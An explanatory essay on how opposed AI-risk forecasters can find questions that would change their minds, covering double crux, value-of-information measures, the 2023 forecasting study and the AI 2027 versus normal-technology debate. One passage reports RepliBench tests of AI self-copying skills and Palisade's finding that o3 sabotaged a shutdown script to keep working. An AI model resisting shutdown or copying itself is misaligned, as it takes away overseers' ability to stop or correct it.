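A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's view on the matter in dispute. Suppose someone wants AI companies to stop releasing downloadable models, and their only reason is that they think the models will help amateurs make biological weapons. Their crux is whether the models would give amateurs real help, because they would drop the objection if they learned the answer was no. They may also worry about jobs, but that worry is not a crux if good news about jobs wouldn't change their mind about the models.

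The Center for Applied Rationality, a Californian non-profit that runs workshops on reasoning, teaches a procedure called double crux. Two people state their disagreement as precisely as they can. Each lists the beliefs their view depends on, and they compare lists until they find a belief they disagree about that would change either person's mind if they turned out to be wrong about it. They then investigate that belief instead of the original question, or repeat the procedure on it. If the opponent in the example supports releasing the models only because they think amateurs would get no help, an experiment with amateurs could change either person's mind.

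Double crux makes people look for weak points in their own position instead of their opponent's. It suits disputes over probabilities less well, because an answer is more likely to shift someone's estimate from, say, 20% to 26% than to reverse their opinion. In these disputes, opponents also need to know how far each possible answer would move them and how likely each answer is.

### Why nobody can expect to move in a known direction

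Ann thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe. She gives a 60% chance that evaluators will find some dangerous ability in AI models by 2030. If they do, she will raise her estimate to 26%, and if they don't, she will lower it to 11%. Call the catastrophe U and the finding Q. Since U can happen only with Q or without it, her figures have to satisfy this equation:

P(U) = P(Q) × P(U if Q) + P(not Q) × P(U if not Q)

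20% = 0.6 × 26% + 0.4 × 11%

Her present probability is the average of her possible later ones, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. She knows her estimate will change, but she can't expect it to rise on average. The finding would raise it by six points and its absence would lower it by nine, but the rise is more likely, so they balance out. If she planned to go up to 26% after a finding and stay at 20% otherwise, the average would be 23.6%, and that should be her estimate now.

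One sceptic in the 2023 study noticed this mistake in their own forecast. They had put the risk of catastrophe at 0.000001%, but they also thought there was about an even chance that events in the next seven years would change that figure, almost certainly upwards. They then thought "maybe that means my forecast is too low", and multiplied it by ten.

The equation also limits how much a confident sceptic can expect to learn. Someone who gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance can think there is at most a 10% chance that their estimate will ever reach 1%, because a 10% chance of believing 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%.

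Prices on betting sites follow the rule quite closely. In *CruxBench*, Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026) looked at 2,088 cases in which a question relevant to a bet on the site Polymarket was answered. They sorted the bets by price and compared the average price over the day before the answer with the average over the day after. The two averages differed by less than about one percentage point in every price band, so nobody could have predicted the direction of the typical move. Bettors whose estimates drift predictably tend to lose money, but someone who publishes an AI timeline every year faces no such penalty. If their revisions keep going in one direction, they may have been slow to take in what they already knew, though a run of real surprises would look the same.

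### When the answer widens the gap

Ben gives catastrophe a 1% chance and thinks evaluators have only a 10% chance of finding the dangerous ability. His figures satisfy the equation too, since 0.1 × 5.5% + 0.9 × 0.5% = 1%.

| | Ann | Ben | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that evaluators find the ability | 60% | 10% | |
| Chance of catastrophe now | 20% | 1% | 19 |
| If they find it | 26% | 5.5% | 20.5 |
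| If they don't | 11% | 0.5% | 10.5 |

The finding would worry both of them but widen the gap between their estimates, because Ann's would rise by more points than Ben's. The gap would narrow only if evaluators found nothing. The expected gap is 16.5 points using Ann's probabilities (0.6 × 20.5 + 0.4 × 10.5) and 11.5 points using Ben's (0.1 × 20.5 + 0.9 × 10.5).

Ann and Ben therefore both expect the gap to shrink, and each expects this to happen because the other's probability changes. Ann expects Ben to rise from 1% to 3.5% on average, while she stays at 20%. Ben expects Ann to fall from 20% to 12.5% on average, while he stays at 1%. They can both expect this without being stubborn, because under the equation neither can expect their own probability to change on average, but each can expect a change from someone whose probability for Q they think is wrong.

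A question can be expected to narrow a dispute, measured in percentage points, only if the opponents disagree about how likely each answer is. If Ann and Ben agreed about how likely the finding was, neither could expect the other's forecast to change on average, and the expected gap could not fall below the present 19 points. The answer must also matter to the opponents, and in the study the answer to the question about compulsory testing of AI systems did not.

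Ann and Ben should write these numbers down before they learn the answer. Otherwise, if 2030 passes without a finding, Ann may decide that its absence never meant much, and Ben may likewise dismiss an alarming finding if there is one.

### Putting a number on a crux

Rosenberg and colleagues measured each question's quality in two ways. "Value of information" is how much one person expects to learn from the answer. "Value of discrimination" is how much closer the answer should bring two people's views.

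Both measures use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far a new probability *a* is from an old probability *b*:

KL(*a*, *b*) = *a* × log(*a*/*b*) + (1 − *a*) × log((1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*))

Forecasters can score themselves by the logarithm of the probability they gave to whatever happened. The divergence is the average improvement in that score from forecasting *a* instead of *b*, when *a* is the correct probability. Rosenberg and colleagues preferred logarithms to plain differences in probability because they think a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%.

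The value of information is the divergence for each answer, weighted by how likely the person thinks that answer is:

VOI = P(Q) × KL(P(U if Q), P(U)) + P(not Q) × KL(P(U if not Q), P(U))

With logarithms to base 10, Ann's value of information is 0.6 × 0.0046 + 0.4 × 0.0126, or 0.0078. To interpret that figure, she needs to compare it with the most she could learn, which is the value of an oracle revealing whether the catastrophe will happen. Ann's maximum is 0.217, so the evaluators' answer is worth 3.6% of the oracle's. Ben's value of information is 0.0028 and his maximum is 0.0243, which gives 11%. Ann expects to learn more in absolute terms, but Ben's percentage is higher because he was already so sure of his forecast that he had far less to learn.

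The weighting matters because the most shocking events make poor cruxes if nobody expects them. The median sceptic in the study would have raised their forecast from 0.1% to 1.3% if AI caused two disasters by 2030, the second much larger than the first. But the same group gave this only a 0.25% chance of happening, so they expected to learn almost nothing from watching for it. The report calls such events "red flags", which are unlikely to settle an argument but are useful to anyone planning an emergency response.

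For the value of discrimination, the disagreement *D* between two people is the divergence of Ann's probability from Ben's plus the divergence of Ben's from Ann's. It measures what each would gain by adopting the other's view if the other were right. The value of discrimination is the present disagreement minus the expected one:

VOD = *D* now − [*p* × *D* if Q + (1 − *p*) × *D* if not Q]

Here *p* is a compromise between the two people's probabilities for Q, calculated by taking the geometric mean of their odds and converting it to a probability. Ann's odds are 3 to 2 and Ben's are 1 to 9, so *p* is 29%.

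| | Gap in percentage points | Ann's estimate divided by Ben's | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 19 | 20 | 0.265 |
| If evaluators find the ability | 20.5 | 4.7 | 0.160 |
| If they don't | 10.5 | 22 | 0.146 |

The value of discrimination is 0.265 − (0.29 × 0.160 + 0.71 × 0.146) = 0.115, or about 43% of the present disagreement. If disagreement is measured in percentage points instead, the same compromise probability gives an expected gap of 13.4 points, about 29% smaller than the present gap.

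Which answer widens the gap also depends on the scale. If the evaluators find something, the gap in points widens, but the ratio shrinks from 20 to less than 5 because Ben's estimate rises more than fivefold. If they find nothing, the gap in points almost halves, while the ratio grows slightly. Anyone who says an event brought two camps together should therefore say how they measured the gap.

### What the study's questions were worth

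Ann and Ben's crux is far better than any the 2023 study found for its median pair. The closest real equivalent was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid being switched off "in the wild". Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with a sceptic and a concerned participant, whom they call Blake and Yael.

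| | Blake | Yael | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that evaluators reach this conclusion | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Chance of existential catastrophe now | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

The formula for the value of discrimination gives 5.35%. In points, learning the answer would reduce the gap from nearly 23 to an expected value of about 21.7, a drop of roughly one point. (The report gives 21.5 because it applies the 5.35% to the gap in points.) Blake would hardly move in either case. Almost all of the expected agreement comes from Yael becoming less worried if 2030 passes without the discovery, which both of them think is the more likely result.

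The medians of the two groups show a similar pattern. Sceptics would have raised their estimate tenfold, to 1%, if evaluators reached the conclusion, but they gave that only a 1% chance. Even so, the question would have reduced disagreement more than any other in the set for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of opponents, counting two slightly different versions of it. The runner-up did so for seven pairs.

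Participants also interpreted the same answer differently. Some concerned participants would have been more worried by a positive finding because it would mean dangerous AI was closer, while others would have been reassured that evaluators had caught the problem in time. One sceptic thought the models might have the three abilities "only barely", and that the discovery would make people work harder on safety. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary objected that one of the listed conditions was much harder to meet than the rest, because leading models run on specialised hardware that would take a team of human engineers to set up.

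Evaluators have since found parts of the combination. In April 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a set of tests of the skills an AI would need to copy itself. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of 20 families of task when given ten attempts at each. Models could rent cloud computers and write programs that spread by themselves, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would last. The same year, Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, reported that OpenAI's o3 model had sabotaged a shutdown script in some laboratory tests so it could carry on with its task. Models have improved a great deal since then, but the study's question requires all three abilities under realistic conditions, so a sceptic could accept each of these results without counting any as the answer.

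### Why each side's best questions left the other cold

The sceptics' reasons for doubt were that killing everybody is hard and that the case for power-seeking AI is mostly theoretical. Apart from the questions about whether trusted colleagues would change their minds, their best questions fit these reasons. One was whether top forecasters would come to think it at least 90% likely that a technology capable of causing human extinction would exist by 2100. Others were whether an AI had swung an election without being told to, and whether a developer had tried to shut down an expensive AI because it was seeking power.

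The concerned group's best questions included whether major powers would go to war and whether evaluators would find the dangerous abilities described above. Another was whether anyone would solve, in theory, the problem of giving AI the right goals, as judged by experts the group chose. Both groups gave this a 5% chance. A solution would have cut the concerned group's median estimate from 25% to 2% and left the sceptics' median unchanged. Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that investigating one group's main uncertainties would often do little to persuade the other.

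Some answers would drive opponents further apart. The most divisive question was whether leading AI safety researchers would halve their estimates of the risk. Riley, a concerned participant, started at 30% and would have dropped to 15% if they did and risen to about 34% if they didn't. Claire, a sceptic, would have stayed at 0.0000001% in either case. Riley gave the researchers a 20% chance of halving their estimates and Claire gave them 1%, so both thought it probably wouldn't happen. That outcome would leave Riley slightly more worried and the pair further apart.

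Economic growth was a surprisingly weak crux. The median person in each group said that learning whether American growth averaged at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030 wouldn't change their estimate. Many participants didn't find 4% very remarkable, since the American economy had grown that fast in the late 1990s. They also found fast growth hard to interpret, because it could be a sign that AI was becoming powerful or that people controlled it well enough to make money from it.

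The study also included a question about a much larger jump, in which world output rises at least 15% above its previous peak in a single year by 2070. This was the most informative question for the concerned group, but learning the answer would tend to widen the gap between paired opponents' estimates. One concerned participant would have lowered their estimate after such a year, because humanity would have built AGI and survived it. By the averaging rule, that person must raise their estimate if such growth never happens, an outcome the median sceptic thought 98% likely.

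The evidence for these rankings is thin, because the groups were small and spent about ten minutes on most questions. When Rosenberg and colleagues resampled the participants to see how much the order depended on chance, the top few questions mostly kept their ranks, but the order of many of the sceptics' other questions was close to random.

The Forecasting Research Institute suggests a deeper reason for the weak results. If a single question could settle a large disagreement, it argues, the people involved would probably disagree less already. That seems right for most disputes but not all. The full report gives an invented counterexample in which Alice puts the probability of extinction at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%, yet both would say 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030 and less than 1% if it didn't. They disagree only about whether that growth will happen, so the answer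 would remove nearly all of their disagreement. The sceptics and the concerned group had no such question, because they disagreed about what the events would mean as well as whether they would occur.

### Finding better questions

One way to get better cruxes is to ask for them systematically. For *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. They first asked for the person's probability of extinction from AI by 2100. They then asked for an event that was at least 10% likely to happen by 2030 and would raise that estimate a lot, and what the new estimate would be. Next they asked the person to suppose that event had happened and to name another by a later date, and then another. The result is a "conditional tree", which is like a scenario but gives a probability for every branch.

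The researchers turned the answers into 75 precise questions and had eight superforecasters rate them. Those with a 2030 deadline were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two public forecasting sites. The best question, about AI causing large-scale deaths to which governments respond ineffectively, was about 6% as informative as the oracle's answer, compared with 0.3% for the best of the popular questions. The comparison slightly favors the researchers' method, since people don't write questions for forecasting sites mainly to learn about extinction. It still suggests that the most popular public questions are poor guides to the larger dispute.

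Small differences in wording can make a question about an important issue useless. Both groups in the 2023 study thought it important whether AI systems with very different goals would all seek power. But a question about whether four peer-reviewed papers would demonstrate this had no value to the median member of either group, partly because some participants thought such papers would be easy to produce. Wording can also let each side imagine a different event. If people are asked to suppose that an AI has resisted being shut down, a worried person may picture it defying a government, while a sceptic may picture a technicality in a laboratory.

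Dai and colleagues give an example from outside AI. After thieves stole jewels from the Louvre in October 2025, two AI models each proposed a crux for whether anyone would return them by the end of the year. One crux was whether police would identify or arrest a suspect, and the other was whether they would both arrest and charge one. Police arrested two people on 25 October, and the betting odds moved sharply. When charges followed four days later, the odds already reflected most of the news. By the researchers' measure, the first question captured nearly seventy times as much information as the second.

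The same study tested whether AI can find cruxes by itself. Eight models proposed questions for 293 Polymarket bets, and the researchers scored each model by how far the odds moved when its questions were answered. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 0.016 bits. Picking moments at random would have scored 0.007, and picking the largest move with hindsight would have scored 0.129. Models that were better in general wrote better cruxes, so today's models would probably do better than these, which came out in early 2026 or before. Unrelated news on the same day can also move a market's odds, so the scores are a better measure of a model's questions as a whole than of any single question.

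### Supposing the same future

Opponents can also locate their disagreement by imagining the same future and comparing what they think would follow. If they agree, they must disagree about whether that future will arrive. If they don't, better forecasts of AI progress won't settle that disagreement. The LessWrong post *all forecasting is conditional forecasting* suggests borrowing the structure of another person's reasoning and filling in one's own probabilities, since people find it easier to correct a flawed model than to build one. It also warns that opponents often see the world so differently that a list of shared questions fails to capture their disagreement.

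A request to suppose that something happens can be read in two ways. Forecasters told to suppose that America passes strict AI laws by 2030 could consider only the effect of the laws, which might well make AI safer. Or they could consider what else must have happened for Congress to pass them, and conclude that AI had become frightening. Most participants in the 2023 study seem to have done the second, so their answers don't show whether they thought a law would help.

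In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) used conditional scenarios to examine a dispute among economists. They also surveyed AI company staff, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. All participants gave forecasts for the American economy, then gave them again assuming that AI progress up to 2030 had been slow, moderate or rapid.

In the "rapid" scenario, AI can do most cognitive and physical tasks better than people, and as cheaply and reliably as people do them today. It can do years of research in months or days, outperform every freelance programmer and paralegal, and write a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize and then negotiate the contract. Robots can help in any home or factory. The scenario describes only what AI can do, and the survey included a reminder that laws, habits and technical difficulties might delay its use.

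| | Without supposing a scenario | Supposing rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth of the American economy | 2.5% (median in every group) | 3.5% (economists) |
| Share of adults working or looking for work in 2050 | Small fall from today's 62%, in line with an ageing population | 55% (economists) |

The average economist gave a 61% chance of moderate or rapid progress, so doubt about the technology doesn't explain these modest forecasts. Under rapid progress, experts attributed about half of the fall in the workforce, or roughly ten million jobs, to AI. The economists also expected the richest tenth of households to hold 80% of the country's wealth by 2050. These are large changes, but America had growth that fast after the Second World War and a workforce that small before most women took paid jobs.

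Karger and colleagues then asked where the experts' disagreement came from. Each person's overall forecast is an average of their forecasts for the three scenarios, weighted by how likely they think each scenario is, so two people can differ over the weights or over the forecasts. In an invented example with two scenarios, one economist gives rapid progress a 20% chance and expects growth of 3% if it happens and 2% if not, which averages to 2.2%. Another gives it a 40% chance and expects 7% if it happens and 2% if not, which averages to 4%. Adopting the second economist's probability of rapid progress would raise the first's overall forecast only to 2.4%, while adopting the second's forecast of growth under rapid progress would raise it to 3%.

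A variance decomposition does something similar for everyone in the survey at once. It attributed most of the experts' disagreement about the long-run economy to different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do, and less to beliefs about how fast AI would improve. The economist Tom Cunningham had argued the opposite in 2025. There was also more disagreement within each profession than between professions.

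The result supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that faster invention leaves the important questions open, but the scenarios stop in 2030 while the long-run forecasts run to 2050. Two people could both accept the "rapid" scenario and still give very different forecasts for 2050, because one expects AI to keep improving after 2030 until it is far beyond any human and the other expects it to level off. The decomposition would count that as a disagreement about economic effects, although it is at least partly about AI progress. A follow-up could test this by also asking people to assume a level of capability in 2040.

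For the years up to 2030, the finding suggests that arguing about test scores is a poor use of economists' time. They might learn more by checking whether companies that already have very capable AI produce more, employ fewer people, or run into the delays that the slower forecasts assume.

### A bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

In late 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the speed of AI progress with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who founded the organisation that METR later split from. Christiano expected AI to transform the economy through fast but fairly smooth growth, with years of visible upheaval before the most powerful systems arrived. Yudkowsky expected the decisive advances to be more abrupt. They had trouble finding anything to bet on, because their forecasts were similar until quite late in AI's development.

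Yudkowsky and Christiano eventually found that they disagreed about how soon an AI would be capable of a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that it would happen by the end of 2025. Christiano looked through past problems and medal thresholds and settled on 8%, close to what the experts in the 2022 tournament said. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an experimental model had solved five of that year's six problems within the contest's time limits, enough for gold.

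Yudkowsky won, and the result favours his view by two to one. Someone who had thought the two men equally likely to be right should have moved to about 67% for Yudkowsky. If no AI had reached gold, the same person should have moved to only 52% for Christiano. Before the contest, that person could have calculated the question's value of information, which is about 1% of what they would learn from being told which man was right. Both men had thought gold unlikely, so even a surprising result could do little to show which of them was right.

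The result may also have little to do with abruptness. In 2024 Google DeepMind's systems finished one point short of gold, although they took up to three days on some problems. Going from silver to gold in a year, and from days to hours, suggests that progress was faster than Christiano had guessed, but it could easily be part of a smooth trend. Ten independent results that each favoured the same side by two to one would together favour it by about a thousand to one, but results in mathematics and programming are seldom independent, as the 2022 tournament showed.

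Christiano had earlier proposed a test much closer to the actual dispute: whether the world economy will double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. It will if progress is smooth, but it may not if there is a sudden leap. But the upheaval they were arguing about will be well under way by the time anyone knows the answer.

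## What have opposed forecasters agreed on about AI timelines?

People who expect very different futures from AI have agreed on a good deal about the next few years, and on several policies. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025, lists eleven points on which three *AI 2027* authors and both *AI as Normal Technology* authors agreed. One was that AI able to do virtually everything people do would probably not arrive before 2029. Within a year, new forecasts from the *AI 2027* side had largely undercut that point. An earlier conversation between three forecasters shows how such agreements can depend on wording, and how much people change their forecasts when events surprise them.

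### Three timelines in 2023

In *AI Timelines* (2023), Habryka hosted a three-hour written conversation on LessWrong between Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy; Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI; and Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI. Each had spent hundreds of hours or more on the subject. Habryka asked when AI would be able to replace 99% of the jobs that were fully remote at the time. Their median estimates were four years away for Kokotajlo, 13 for Cotra and 40 for Erdil.

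Cotra and Kokotajlo reasoned mainly from computing power. They estimated how much would be needed to train AGI, counted better algorithms as a reduction in that amount, and asked when companies would have enough. Erdil thought there was a 50% chance that, looking back in 30 years, he would find that this kind of model had captured most of what mattered. He more or less agreed with Cotra if the model was right, but if it was wrong, he saw no other clear route to AGI and expected a long wait. Overall, he thought there was a 20% chance that AGI would take more than 175 years.

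In 2023, companies could still train much larger models just by buying more of the available chips, but within a few years they would need more chip factories, and growth would slow. Kokotajlo thought AI would probably be able to replace remote workers before that slowdown, while Cotra put the chance at about 25%. She remarked that so little evidence separates 25% from 50% that the difference is hard to argue about. Someone at 25% would move to 50% after seeing evidence that is three times as likely if AI will be able to replace remote workers by then as if it won't.

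Cotra and Erdil also thought Kokotajlo had left too little room for delay. He replied that people underestimate delays when they imagine a series of steps, but not when they extend a measured trend. He could picture the milestone arriving in 2025, and had already doubled the wait to get his estimate of 2027.

The third issue was how well AI could learn unfamiliar skills from a few examples, which people do easily and the models of 2023 did badly. Erdil thought this weakness might keep AI from automating research for a long time. Cotra also expected the weakness to last, but thought companies could train AI directly on research engineering, giving it specialized instincts for code. They discussed a test in which an AI trained on platform and adventure games would try a first-person shooter, a type of game it had never seen. If it played decently after an hour, Erdil would move towards Cotra's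 timeline, and Cotra would move towards Kokotajlo's.

Kokotajlo then sketched a fast scenario in six stages. For each stage, each forecaster estimated how likely "AGI by 2027" would be if events had reached that point.

| Stage, with its date in the story | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the story starts | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| 1. A model better than GPT-4 can use a screen, keyboard and mouse (early 2024) | 50% | 28% | 6% |
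| 2. Its maker trains it as a general assistant (third quarter of 2024) | 65% | 37% | 12% |
| 3. A bigger model plays some video games decently at the first try (early 2025) | 70% | 50% | 15% |
| 4. Millions treat AI as a co-worker, and AI researchers are said to be twice as productive (third quarter of 2025) | 90% | 75% | 30% |
| 5. AI does basically all the work of AI research (early 2026) | 95% | 87% | 95% |
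| 6. Superintelligence (third quarter of 2026) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The gap between Kokotajlo and Erdil widens from 44 points to 60 by the fourth stage, then disappears at the fifth. They agree there because of the wording, which Erdil took to mean that AI was running the whole company, something he thought only AGI could do. He said that if AI had automated only the research, his figure would be far below 95% and might be barely higher than at the fourth stage.

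In a later comment on *AI Timelines*, Kokotajlo judged that events had roughly reached stage 4, a few months later than in the story. His 2023 figures implied that he should then be 90% sure of AGI by 2027. But *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which Kokotajlo co-wrote, gave only a 35–65% chance that AI would outdo top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, even after its forecasts had moved sharply towards earlier dates. The comparison is loose because the 2023 story never defined AGI, but he seems either to have overestimated how much he would learn from reaching stage 4 or to have been generous in judging that events had reached it.

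### How far the three moved

By early 2025, Kokotajlo's median was still 2027. Cotra's had shortened to about the same as that of another commenter, who placed himself at the geometric midpoint between her 2023 median of 13 years and Kokotajlo's of four, or about seven years. Erdil's had shortened from 40 years to 30.

Cotra had helped fund tests of AI agents on tasks that take experts between 15 minutes and a few hours. She had expected AI to master these tasks in two to three years, but it seemed likely to take half that time. She had also expected a product that could reliably book flights and restaurants to appear before AI mastered these tasks, but none had, and she still got almost no use from AI agents herself. She saw this as some evidence for longer timelines. Kokotajlo gave it very little weight because he expected good assistants to arrive only a year or two before superintelligence.

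Erdil accepted that AI was moving faster than he had expected when he described his median future. He had guessed that AI might reach gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in five years, and it took less than two. He had pictured single AI companies earning perhaps $30 billion a year after ten years, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together reached that rate after two, which he found especially striking. But he didn't cut his timeline by half or more, because AI's ability to stay coherent and act on its own over long tasks had improved only about as fast as he had predicted.

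Whether the three forecasters had converged depends on how the gap is measured. The gap between Kokotajlo's and Erdil's dates fell from 36 years to about 28. But in 2023 Erdil expected the wait to be ten times as long as Kokotajlo did, and that ratio was at least as large in early 2025, because Kokotajlo had kept the same date as it drew closer.

Soon after the conversation, Kokotajlo and Erdil found a better question over dinner. Kokotajlo is a philosopher who doesn't write code, and he had ideas for experiments that he needed engineers to run. He thought AI assistants would probably be able to replace those engineers within four years, while Erdil thought they probably wouldn't within 15. By Kokotajlo's account in the comments on *AI Timelines*, Erdil would move towards Kokotajlo's view if it happened within four years, by late 2027, and Kokotajlo would move towards Erdil's if it didn't.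 The question's main weakness is that Kokotajlo would have to judge his own experience.

Kokotajlo and others have since repeated the scenario exercise with new participants, who said the discussion was less valuable than having to write out their own median scenario. Later versions have mostly kept the writing part. This evidence is only what participants reported, but it suggests that people may learn more from spelling out what they expect than from hearing it criticised.

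### Six objections to "normal technology"

The two camps had less common ground when they began to debate each other directly. In the summer of 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argued against six claims that it attributed to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay.

| Claim, as the AI Futures Project put it | Its objection |
|---|---|
| Advanced AI will spread slowly | The boldest users set the pace, and the most important ones are AI companies, governments and armed forces |
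| AI progress has strict speed limits | Teenagers learn to drive in months. Self-driving cars took decades because AI learns inefficiently, and that can improve |
| Superintelligence is meaningless or impossible | Close comparisons of intelligence are hard, but Mozart was plainly cleverer than a tree shrew, and nothing fixes the ceiling at the human level |
| People can control AI without giving it the right goals | That may work while AI is near the human level, but a spy agency with good passwords still has to worry about double agents |
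| "Speculative" risks deserve less attention | Estimates of the risk of nuclear war vary widely too, and people who waited for proof about COVID in early 2020 acted too late |
| Distant risks can wait | People now wish that earlier generations had acted on climate change, public debt and antibiotic resistance |

The first objection shows how far apart the two sides were even about present AI use. Narayanan and Kapoor's survey figures show 12% of doctors asking a chatbot for a second opinion, while the AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% had used ChatGPT in clinical decisions. Both figures date from around 2024, so the surveys must have asked different questions or reached different doctors. The objection would hold even if few doctors used AI. If AI companies can use their own models to speed up research, slow adoption in hospitals won't prevent an explosion in AI capabilities,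 though it may well delay the effects on patients.

Narayanan and Kapoor declined to answer point by point. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they said the reply, which they credit to Alexander, mostly talked past them, and any answer of theirs would probably do the same. Their example is a prediction that AI will not do much better than trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections. Alexander objected that there was no reason for evolution to have brought human brains to the limit of what is possible. But Narayanan and Kapoor count people's tools, including AI, as part of human ability, so they were comparing AI with people who use AI, while Alexander was comparing it with brains. They found moderated conversation more productive, and had taken part in eight to ten such conversations over the previous year.

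They warn against a position midway between the two accounts for a similar reason. Someone who accepts fast automated research from *AI 2027* and decades of slow adoption from Narayanan and Kapoor needs to explain why the resulting AI can't speed up adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that if they are wrong, they are probably wrong "wholesale".

The argument is a good reason not to blend the two stories, but a reader can still be unsure which one is true. Suppose a reader gives each an even chance, and expects upheaval around 2030 under one and around 2070 under the other. The average is 2050, which neither story predicts, and a plan made for that year could be too late for the first and far too early for the second. It is better to keep both dates in mind and look for evidence of which story is true. Erdil did something like this in 2023, when he gave the computing-power model a 50%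 chance and worked out his timeline with and without it.

### Two days looking for a disagreement

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, hosted a workshop attended by Thomas Larsen of the *AI 2027* team, Kapoor, and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini. The participants spent two days looking for questions about the near future on which the two sides strongly disagreed. They were "quite surprised when the effort failed". They disagreed greatly about the long run, but their predictions for the next few years overlapped a great deal.

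Carlini then drafted the joint essay from his conversations with both sides, and Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen, Narayanan and Kapoor rewrote it until it represented their views. Its eleven points differ in kind, and most are closely tied to a question the two sides still dispute. The essay uses "strong AGI" to mean AI that can do virtually everything top humans can, at least as well as they do, and faster and cheaper.

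| Shared point | Kind | What still divides them |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Before strong AGI, AI is a normal technology | Conditional | How long that period will last |
| 2. Strong AGI built and deployed within a decade would not be normal | Conditional | Whether anyone could build it that soon |
| 3. AI will soon match experts on most existing benchmarks | Forecast | How much the scores say about real work |
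| 4. AI may still fail at simple errands in 2029, and strong AGI will probably not have arrived | Forecast | How soon afterwards AI will overcome these failures |
| 5. AI will matter at least as much as the internet | Forecast | How much more it could matter |
| 6. Nobody has solved the problem of giving AI the right goals | Present fact, with a call for research | Whether other safeguards could contain strong AGI |
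| 7. AI must not control critical systems | Policy | Whether it could do so later, after rigorous proof of safety |
| 8. AI companies should be open about safety and accept outside audits | Policy | Little |
| 9. Governments need the expertise to follow AI | Policy | Little |
| 10. The spread of AI through the economy is generally good | Value judgement, with policy implications | How fast it will happen |
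| 11. A secret explosion in AI capabilities would be dangerous | Conditional, with a policy | Whether such an explosion is likely |

The first two points depend most on the definition of strong AGI. A technology is "normal" in this sense partly because, when it takes over one task, people move to another that it can't do. Strong AGI can by definition do the other task too, so this pattern can't continue. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept the second point without expecting it ever to matter, because they think strong AGI can't be built in a laboratory and would require long experience in the real world, which would limit the pace of development. They concede, though, that if strong AGI is built and deployed within the decade, their view has failed or is no longer useful.

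The first point is harder to reconcile with *AI 2027*. Asterisk's essay says that before strong AGI, automating parts of AI research will speed up the whole "but not dramatically so". In the scenario, algorithmic progress is already ten times faster than normal in June 2027, five months before the arrival of an AI vastly better than the best human researchers. A footnote addresses this by adding that, on *AI 2027*'s view, AI may stop being normal somewhat before strong AGI arrives. The two sides therefore agree about the early part of the period before strong AGI but may disagree about the end of it, which matters most.

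Some of the forecasts are also too weak to rule much out. All the authors think it "possible" that AI will match the best humans on the main benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, but a forecast that something is possible can hardly turn out wrong. None of them would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris by the end of 2029. Cotra's experience suggests that both could easily come true, since she saw AI agents master programming tests faster than she had expected, but they remained useless for her errands.

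Forecasters can agree that strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029 while giving it very different odds. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, agreed "only barely" with that statement in November 2025, when their medians for strong AGI were 2030, 2033 and 2035 respectively. If one person gives arrival before 2029 a 40% chance and another gives it 1%, both can accept the statement, but an arrival by then would favour the first person's forecast by forty to one. Their agreement on the statement therefore conceals one of their more informative disagreements.

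### The shared forecast for 2029, seen from 2026

The firmest shared forecast was that the world in early 2029 would probably still look basically as it did in 2025, with people employed to do most things, and that AI would not be able to "independently discover new science".

In November 2026, more than two years before that date, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Whether this contradicts the forecast depends on the word "independently", which the essay doesn't define. If it means producing important new knowledge that people had failed to find, the proof is strong evidence against the forecast. If it means choosing a question, designing the research and producing work that experts accept, all without human direction, the proof doesn't show that the forecast was wrong, because mathematicians had posed the question long before. On either reading, the result is much closer to what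 the essay ruled out for 2029 than its readers would have expected by 2026.

The forecast about strong AGI has held up no better with the people who made it. The *AI 2027* team wrote the joint essay when its timelines were unusually long. When the scenario came out in April 2025, the medians were 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for both Lifland and Larsen. All three then moved their medians later by two to four years, partly because they had improved their forecasting model. But in spring 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues moved their forecasts for automated coding to earlier dates, and in August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported slightly shorter timelines.

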